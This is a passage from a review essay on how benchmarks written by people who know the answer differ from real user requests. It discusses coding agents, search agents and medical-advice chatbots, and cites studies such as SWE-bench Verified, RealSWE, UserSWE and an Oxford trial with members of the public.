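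The models also gave too much weight to the questions that had prompted the proposals, although they and the human judges had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. There were only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that a request written to fit an existing answer can distort a model's judgement as well as its responses.

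Training a model to match labels like these would recreate the original dilemma, with experts as the judges who don't know the answer. The model would learn which proposals appeal to researchers, and some of those might not lead to useful results. Researchers can avoid relying on opinion where an experiment can measure success. But much safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet, and no current experiment can show which proposal would make them safer.

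## Effects on coding and search benchmarks

Makers of coding and search benchmarks can avoid most disputes between experts by choosing tasks that a program can check. For a search task, the program usually matches a short answer, and for a coding task, it runs tests on the code. Somebody has to know a correct solution before anyone can score a model. That knowledge may shape the request or determine which requests stay in the benchmark.

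### Search questions built around an answer

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test whether AI agents can find obscure facts on the web. Its question writers started from a fact and composed a question around it. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. BrowseComp's creators confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without web browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer them.

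*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) explains a similar procedure for another benchmark, LiveDRBench. In one example, the researchers began with a scientific article and noted details such as who took part, what symptoms they had and which chemicals the treatment used. The question then gave those details and asked for the article. Working backward like this makes a question hard to answer but easy to check. In a collection of a million articles, if each of three unrelated details fits 1% of them, the number that fit all three is about

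1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

An agent that searches for any one detail has to look through 10,000 articles, while a checker only has to compare one title with the stored answer.

Someone who had read the article and lost track of it might ask such a question. But they could misremember a detail, and they couldn't know whether the details they remembered fit only one article. LiveDRBench checks this by hand and, if several articles fit, changes the details or accepts more answers.

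*From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) distinguishes "deep search", where a system succeeds by finding a unique fact, from "deep research", where a request can have several good answers and the system has to decide what to cover. Many people who want help with research have requests of the second kind. BrowseComp is good evidence of how well an agent can find a fact, but weak evidence of how well it would help someone compare pension plans, since no single answer exists and the person may not have mentioned their age.

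*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes a way to make research benchmarks more like real use. The researchers collected pairs of queries from real users, each an initial query and its clarified version. A language model then rewrote 176 of the clarified queries to leave information out, producing 486 variants. When shown a human-written query and a model-written one, GPT-4o picked out the human-written query 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o may be a poor judge of this, but the human queries in the comparison are at least what people typed before clarifying their request. The researchers then applied the same rewriting to queries from existing benchmarks.

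### How reviewers filtered SWE-bench

Most people who supplied the requests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, were reporting problems with open-source software on GitHub, not writing for a benchmark. Many of them did not know how to fix the problem described in their report, which GitHub calls an issue. Someone later submitted a fix and tests in a pull request, a package of changes to the code. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own changes pass the tests.

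OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to produce a more reliable set of 500. They flagged 38.3% for issue descriptions that gave too little detail and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks.

The reviewers knew the solution when they judged whether an issue was clear. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to familiarise themselves with the pull request before reading the issue. They then had to imagine an engineer who had only the issue and the code and could not ask for clarification. Students given a similar task in Fischhoff's experiments could not fully set aside an outcome they had learned.

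This knowledge could bias the reviewers in either direction. A vague issue may look clear to someone who has just seen the fix, so it stays in the benchmark. But the fix can also expose an omission that nobody would notice from the issue alone. In one example, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. An engineer might reasonably make the setting work, but the actual fix left it without effect and added a warning that it would be removed in a later version. The test required the exact wording of that warning. Reviewers needed to see the fix to catch this, but they could have rated the issue's clarity first.

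The rule for combining the reviews also favoured complete requests. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious problem. If each reviewer independently had a 15% chance of flagging an issue, its chance of removal would be

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

OpenAI acknowledged that this was probably overzealous. However, reviewers could keep an issue with "some blanks to fill in" if it had a sensible interpretation, so some issues in the final set are incomplete.

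GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports OpenAI's view that the filtering removed impossible tasks, not just difficult ones. The filtering is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can fix a well-described bug. Testing what an agent does with a poorly described bug would require some of the discarded issues and a scoring method that gives credit for asking a question.

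### What real coding requests leave out

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. All the developers had public projects and had chosen to log their sessions, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most. The most common specific purpose of their messages was understanding existing code, at 18.2%. Creating new code and debugging made up 12.1% each, so benchmarks of only those two tasks leave out most of what these developers asked for.

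In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared real requests with benchmark tasks, using an earlier version of the collection that had 5,851 sessions. They took the first message of each session, kept those that asked for new code or debugging, and removed text the user had not written, which left 718 requests. The benchmark tasks were 1,229 from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark that also draws on real software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to identify the kinds of information in each request.

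| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement and nothing else | 64.2% | 2.5% |
| Problem statement, alone or with extras such as links and dates | 88% | 7% |
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

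For a new feature, the "problem statement" is a description of the feature. The real requests differed much less in length than in content from the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. The requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the benchmarks.

The 88% figure covers what developers typed, but their agents may have received more. Of the 871 messages that Kim and colleagues discarded, 523 were plans that Claude Code had written. A developer who works out a plan with an agent and then tells it to proceed has given it more detail than they typed. The researchers also discarded requests containing only a link to an issue, where the agent might have found a full description.

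To find out whether the missing information matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks without changing the code fix that each one called for:

1. GPT-5.4 sorted the original text by kind of information, without changing the wording.
2. It then rephrased the text in the casual, direct style of the real requests, while preserving error messages and other technical content.
3. The researchers assembled versions of each task with different combinations of information.

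The main test used the same mix of information as real requests. About three-quarters of the tasks had only a problem statement, such as "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command", and the rest included additional information. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Realistic tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
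| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% of a model's original score. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. Kim and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might have inferred more of what was missing.

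In further tests with four of the models, describing the desired behaviour as well as the problem raised the share of bugs fixed by 8.0 points on average, and by at least 7 for each model. Leaving the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and the extras out of the request lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. For new features, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model. When Kim and colleagues rephrased the tasks but kept all the information, results changed little, by an average of 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for new features.

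These results show what happens when instructions omit information, which may not be the same as what happens when the writer doesn't know it. A developer who writes "this crashes on empty input" usually knows what the program should do instead and may consider it too obvious to mention. An agent could often get the missing fact by asking one question. This makes the problem easier to solve than the headache case, where the patient may not know which facts matter.

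In SWE-bench Pro, the original tasks may also contain information that the person who reported the problem didn't have. Each task includes a list of requirements specifying the behaviour the tests will check, and whoever wrote the list presumably knew what those tests were. Kim and colleagues merged this list with the problem statement before sorting the text. For these tasks, removing the desired behaviour may therefore have removed information from a writer who knew the answer. The 8-point figure combines tasks from both benchmarks, so it doesn't isolate any such effect.

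Saving SWE-Bench, an earlier project, also rewrote existing tasks to resemble developers' messages and reported a larger drop. Kim and colleagues point out that its rewriting changed several properties of each request at once, so the drop can't be traced to any one of them. The two projects also used different models and tasks. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that real users' lack of knowledge has a larger effect.

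### Earlier evidence from beginners

An earlier study of beginning programmers also found that the information in a request mattered more than its wording, but it used requests that students wrote in early 2023 for Codex, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete.

In *STUDENTEVAL*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 university students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name and inputs, along with at least three examples of its correct output, and had to describe in English what it should do. They couldn't see the description or solution that an expert had written. Codex tried to write the function from each student's description, which the student could revise if the code failed. The expert's descriptions had worked for all 48 problems, but only 187 of the students' 637 first attempts (about 29%) succeeded.

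Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same data to investigate why. One problem was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply the prices and add the tax but did not mention rounding. A function that followed this explanation would return 15.4401 instead of 15.44 for one of the examples. The student then added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the new code passed.

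Experts listed the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem needed. Students' final descriptions succeeded 86% of the time when they included every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Lucchetti and colleagues also replaced technical terms with near-synonyms and tested the results on two Llama models. Some replacements made the results worse, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different data type in Python. But replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results.

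The gap between 86% and 40% probably overstates the effect of missing information. The experts chose the clues partly by looking at what successful descriptions contained, which makes a link between clues and success more likely. Students who included every clue may also have written better descriptions in other ways. The grocery example is stronger evidence because the student changed only one thing.

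These students could see the correct outputs, and most of the problems came from introductory course materials, so many could probably have written the functions themselves. They still left out necessary facts, as writers who know the answer sometimes do.

### Professional tasks with less context

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on real work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Each task pairs a request with finished work, so whoever wrote the request had a good idea of how the result should look and which files it required.

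Experts in the relevant occupations rated about 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what a task involves, while GDPval gives the model the full context and doesn't let it ask questions.

GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were shortened to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, and GPT-5 had trouble working out the context.

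People learn some of this missing information by doing the task. For example, someone who has finished a financial report knows which of six spreadsheets contained the right figures, but a client who wants the report might not. However, an experienced manager could also know this, and other missing details, such as formatting preferences, have little to do with knowing the answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed all these details together, so their result shows that context matters but not how much of the effect depended on knowledge gained by doing the work.

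### When users can follow up

A sparse first message may do little harm if the user can add information later. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, offers some support for this. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and a language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. But the agents rarely asked for clarification, so users had to notice problems themselves.

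In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. About half (50.9%) had only one user message, and a third had at least three. A single message could mean that the agent succeeded at once or that the user gave up, so these figures don't show how often follow-up messages make up for a poor request.

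Slinko and colleagues also tested whether the timing of information matters. They split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive requests that together kept every requirement. This roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on how many tasks the four models solved. Laban and colleagues found a large drop when they split instructions, but their models often had to guess before they had the necessary facts. In Slinko and colleagues' test, an agent could act on each request as it arrived. The result suggests that a gradual conversation need not make agents less successful, provided that the user eventually states every requirement.

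*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents in conversations with a simulated user. Some earlier benchmarks used a simulated user with a fixed manner, such as a terse senior developer. Wu and colleagues wanted theirs to vary as real users do, so they studied 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant. They classified how clearly each user described the problem and whether the user suggested a cause.

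Among the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% opened with a clear description and no suggestion about the cause, while 19% opened with a clear description and the correct cause. Most of the rest opened with a vague description, a mistaken cause, or both. A benchmark whose requests all point to the faulty code would therefore represent a minority of these users.

The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's 72 tasks that five of the agents had solved by different points in the conversation.

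| Agent | After one turn | Within three turns | Within eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% |

This is good evidence that a single-message test can underestimate what an agent will eventually achieve. Such a test can also mislead a developer choosing between agents, since Fable 5.1 led after one turn but GPT-6-Astra led after eight. But the first column exaggerates how much the agents depended on clarification. In 22 of the tasks, the user raised a second problem only after the agent had fixed the first, so no agent could solve more than about 69% of the tasks in one turn.

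The simulated user was also unusually well informed. A program prepared the facts that the simulated user could reveal, partly from the correct fix, and the simulated user chose its next message using the results of tests that ran after every turn. A real user has to notice a remaining bug before complaining about it. The 81.9% therefore measures an agent's performance with reliable feedback, which many users could not provide.

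### Separating knowledge from completeness

Wu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of what the user knows. They gave four agents the same 50 tasks with two kinds of simulated user. One always described the problem clearly and suggested the right cause. The other varied as real users did, and could be vague or mistaken. They scored each solved task as

(K + 1 − k) / K

where K is the maximum number of turns, here five, and k is the number used. An agent that solves a task on the first turn scores 1, and one that needs three turns scores 0.6. An unsolved task scores 0. A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code counts as half, so asking a question costs less than a failed attempt.

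With the more realistic user, GPT-6-Astra's average score fell from 0.656 to 0.580, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash's from 0.628 to 0.562, and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668. Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. These differences are modest and combine the effects of the user not knowing the cause and describing the problem vaguely.

The other experiments changed something else, or changed several things together.

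| Comparison | What differed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| RealSWE, original and realistic tasks | Kinds of information, length and style | The cost of sparse requests |
| RealSWE, with and without desired behaviour | One kind of information | The value of a fact that the user may know but leave out |
| *Substance Beats Style*, complete and incomplete descriptions | Clues, and the students who wrote them | A link between completeness and success |
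| GDPval, full and shortened prompts | Several kinds of context, and length | The cost of less context |
| JetBrains, whole and split tasks | When the information arrived | The cost of gradual disclosure |
| UserSWE, two kinds of user | Knowledge of the cause, and clarity | Part of the effect of the user's knowledge |

Wu and colleagues' simulator could separate the two effects if one simulated user described every problem clearly without suggesting a cause, and another added the correct cause to the same description. Researchers could also study real users through GitHub's public records, which show whether the person who reported an issue also wrote the fix. Someone who did both may have known the solution when writing the report. Researchers could compare how often agents solve these issues with how often they solve issues that someone else fixed, after matching the two groups for project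 and difficulty. People who fix their own bugs probably know the software better and write clearer reports, so the researchers would also have to check whether the reports pointed to the faulty code.

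## Effects on tests of medical advice

A coding agent can run its program to check whether it works, but a chatbot that gives medical advice depends on what the patient thinks to mention. One trial measured how much worse chatbots do when a member of the public describes the case instead of a doctor. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. Two participants described the same headache and received opposite advice.

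### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. The trial worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the brain haemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance.
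2. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Their combined lists became the answer key.
3. The researchers randomly gave participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or put them in a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.
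4. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care, and named the medical conditions behind the choice.

The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
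| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing care. Everyone worked from the same written facts, so a lack of medical training can't explain why chatbot users were worse at naming relevant conditions.

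For the level of care, the models led their users by only about 12 points on average, because the models often chose wrongly even when given every fact. The scoring may exaggerate their lead in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the answer key. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances to match.

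### Where the correct answers disappeared

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Roughly 26 of the 95 points were therefore lost when the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The writer's knowledge matters mainly in the first stage. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

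Some losses in the first stage had other causes. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld facts to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

The second stage depends on whether users can recognise good advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose the right suggestions only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They were in the same position as a rater who doesn't know the answer, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Giving the chatbot a more complete description would not help users recognise which suggestions are correct.

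In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the trial's data to break the loss into smaller parts.

| Change from the original test | Relevant condition identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None: doctors' text, one message | 95% | |
| Participants' text, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Participants' text, over several messages | 64% | 19 |
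| Participants make the final decision | 34% | 30 |

The 12 points are the closest available estimate of what a doctor's knowledge adds to the description, and they are a fifth of the total loss of 61 points. Raman and colleagues warn that how the loss is divided depends on the order of the steps, so a different order could change the figure. The 19 points may partly reflect the trouble with late information that Laban and colleagues measured.

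Participants were not ill and read the facts from a page, so they could not check their own bodies when the chatbot asked about something the page didn't cover. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what happens with patients. The scenarios mostly concerned familiar conditions, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now old.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

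Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with scores on licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions from the MedQA benchmark, covering the same conditions as their scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

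The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the human results. Had the gap between them been constant, even a large one, developers could still have used exam scores to predict which chatbot would help people most. Chance may explain some of the weak correlation, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned the brain haemorrhage. With six questions, one answer changes the score by 17 points.

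The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they gave a scenario and told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. It consulted each chatbot ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right care either every time or never.

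To see whether the simulation predicted the human results, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line:

human score = a + b × simulated score

The slope b is the predicted change in a chatbot's score with people for each one-point rise in its score with simulated patients. It would be 1 if the simulation tracked people perfectly. For the level of care, b was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had essentially no predictive value.

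The simulated patients may have been partly answer-aware, like the models that wrote search queries in the 2026 experiment. GPT-4o could usually name a relevant condition from the scenario alone, and an instruction to have no medical knowledge would not remove that ability. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the simulated patients may have done better for other reasons, such as reading every reply carefully.

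### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants, so it is unknown whether the gap has shrunk. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on written or simulated cases, which can show how the models handle complete and incomplete information.

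In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini on diagnosing headaches. For each invented patient, they chose one of 33 diagnoses and assigned symptoms that met the official criteria for it. A simulated doctor asked scripted questions covering up to 40 clinical features, and a language model wrote the patient's replies. When the transcript covered all 40 features, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list of diagnoses 97.5% of the time.

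The researchers also produced transcripts that covered as few as eight of the 40 features. When asked about brain scans and lumbar punctures (a test of the fluid around the spine), the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 did so 5.2% of the time with complete transcripts and only 13.8% of the time with the sparsest ones. It listed about 5.3 possible diagnoses in both cases, although it should have been less certain with fewer facts. With the sparsest transcripts, neither model listed subarachnoid haemorrhage for more than half of the patients who had one.

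A newer model can therefore diagnose correctly when it has the facts and still fail to withhold a diagnosis when it lacks them. But the program removed questions at random, while a patient would probably mention the worst symptom and leave out something that seemed unimportant. The models also worked from a finished transcript and could not question the patient.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave one version of each case to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also asked a language model to rewrite the cases as patients might put them,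 without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

| Description of the case | Form of the reply | Acceptable level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient's style, same facts | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient's style, same facts | One of four letters | 84.4% |

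The patient's style made little difference when the facts stayed the same, much as rephrasing made little difference to the coding agents Kim and colleagues tested. The original cases gave exact durations and the number of times someone had used an inhaler. Putting those details in everyday language may make a test look more realistic, but the case's author has still selected the relevant facts.

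The form of the reply mattered more in the four cases that the original study had used to calculate its 52%. With the original format, the six models recommended care with too little urgency in 17% of replies to these cases. With messages in the patient's style and free-text replies, the figure was 50%, but all of those replies recommended being seen the same day, which the scoring counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text replies, the model made going to an emergency department conditional on something it asked the patient to check or report, but the test ended after one reply, so it couldn't show what the patient would have found.

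### Vague opening messages

Patients may also misjudge what is wrong with them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or mistaken complaint and a problem that a clinician can use. The researchers wrote four cases that begin before anyone has closed this gap. One opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next three messages, the patient reveals that they take injections for a "sugar problem", have skipped one, and are breathing strangely. The patient could have diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

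The tests, run on July 28, 2026, covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received each case once with an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice and once without it, so counts in the table are out of 12 unless otherwise noted.

| Behaviour | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 | 0 |
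| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 | 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for the patient to give a clinician | 0 | 10 |

The models often asked good questions without the instruction, but paired them with advice that assumed a harmless cause. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. Sipping water while typing a reply would do a patient little harm, but a patient told it is probably food poisoning might close the chat and go to bed.

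The instruction told the models to ask first and to write a summary, so these changes mainly show that the models can follow it. A second experiment better tests whether they can find the decisive fact. In two of the cases, a simulated patient disclosed clinical facts only when the model asked, until a scripted message revealed the patient's dangerous plan. Before that message, one patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In the other case, about a sore leg, a long car ride that might have caused a blood clot came up in all six conversations.

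A demonstration this small can establish that the behaviour occurs and that an instruction can change it. It can't show how common the behaviour is. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 22% for 12 trials. But Hua and colleagues note that their 12 results are repeated tests of four cases, and the limit for four independent trials would be about 53%. They also did not compare the models with human clinicians or score the transcripts blind, and the scoring categories matched the four parts of the instruction.

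The researchers describe the cases as "physician-authored", and the people who wrote the vague opening messages knew what danger each one concealed. A doctor decided which facts to leave out and when to reveal them, although the misspellings and missing facts make the messages look as if someone who knows little wrote them. Hindsight of the kind Fischhoff studied may also have affected the scoring by making a question about diabetes seem more obvious than it was.

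The study also included no harmless cases. Many people who write "leg sore maybe pulled it" presumably have pulled a muscle. A model that questioned all of them at length would do well on these four cases but might annoy most of its users.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and according to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote scoring rules specific to each one. A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on types of situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians who were trying to make models fail and from HealthSearchQA, a set of questions that people often search for on Google.

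A model wrote most of HealthBench's prompts from types of situations, such as a parent worried about a child's fever, and not necessarily from a diagnosis or a correct response. Known answers therefore shaped these prompts less than they shape exam questions. But the model had no need for an answer, as a patient would, and the physicians' lists limited its topics, so questions that patients have but doctors rarely hear could be missing.

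An invented conversation also has no real patient. If a chatbot asks when the fever began, it can earn credit under the physicians' rules for a sensible question, but there is no true answer to discover. HealthBench scores one response in each conversation, so it can measure whether a model asks, but not whether asking leads to the right advice. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classed 37.5% of 3,692 HealthBench questions as symptom checks, where a missing fact is especially likely to change the advice.

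HealthBench contains vague messages, though researchers who reuse it may remove them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to test the health summaries in Google's search results, and kept 3,611 questions that a medical professional could feasibly answer. It often excluded questions for being "too unspecific to answer". Excluding them makes sense for comparing summaries with doctors' scoring rules, but it repeats the selection that removed unclear issues from SWE-bench.

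*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test of whether models would admit that something was missing or ask about it. The researchers deleted the second half of the user's final message in 50 HealthBench conversations. They acknowledge that this can delete the request itself instead of a medical fact. Patients are also unlikely to leave something out this way, since they usually finish their messages and omit whatever they don't realise is important.

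### Questions from real patients

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, found omissions of this kind. One person asked how to lower a level measured in a laboratory test, and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. A test writer who knew this would probably have put it in the first message or asked a different question.

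Munnangi and Savage (2026) built the benchmark *ThReadMed-QA* from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions from the public. They began with 9,741 conversations, in which professionals had left 41.9% of the patients' questions unanswered, and kept only the 2,437 conversations in which professionals had answered every question. The wording is authentic, but the benchmark leaves out questions that professionals could not or did not want to answer.

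GPT-5, the best of five models, answered 41.2% of the 948 questions fully correctly. Its average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 on their third. Each patient's later messages replied to a physician, not to the model. If the physician had asked when a rash appeared, the next message would give the date even if the model had asked something else. The scoring also used one physician's reply as the standard, though another good doctor might have given different advice. The 41.2% therefore can't be compared directly with results on exam questions, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the patients' lack of knowledge.

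Real patients can respond to the model itself only in a live study. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google asked 130 people to discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. An ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies. A version trained and instructed to seek missing context asked at least one specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and participants rated it as more helpful and better suited to their situation.

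The position of the questions mattered too. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's clarifying questions, partly because the questions were hard to notice in long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The final version put the questions in a separate column from the answer, so its success can't be credited to the questions alone. Participants had no clear preference when choosing which chatbot they would want for a future topic.

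Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was correct, and their participants would have had difficulty spotting mistakes. Having clinicians watch the conversations avoids this problem. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every chat. The preset safety rules never required them to stop a chat, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot drew out more of the important facts than a nurse or a paper form would have.

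## Ways to collect or simulate realistic requests

Few researchers can afford to have physicians watch real patients use a chatbot. Cheaper ways to get realistic requests are to hide the answers from the writers, collect logs from existing chatbots, or have a language model play the user. The table shows how far each method corrects the four distortions that knowing the answer can cause.

| Method | Choice of what to ask | Wording | Details | Only answerable requests | Main cost |
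|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer from a paid asker | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if unanswerable questions stay in | Two groups of workers |
| Use logs of real conversations | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone filters them | Privacy, unusual users and no answer key |
| Prompt a model to play a user with a set task | No | Partly | Partly | No | Checks against real people |
| Train a model on real users' messages | No, if researchers set the task | Mostly | Partly | No, if the task has a known solution | A large log, and a user who may wander off the task |

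### Hiding the answer from the asker

QASPER's question writers saw only a paper's title and abstract, and Dasigi and colleagues hired 51 other people to find the answers. All the workers earned an average of $25 an hour, so nobody gained by writing more questions. Two-thirds of a sample of 200 questions, such as which other political events a database included, applied only to the paper they were written about.

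Good answers are harder to get when one person writes the question and another answers it. The people answering QASPER's questions had to understand research papers and work out what the question writers had meant. In a sample of 100 questions, about 76% of the answers were correct, though 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer.

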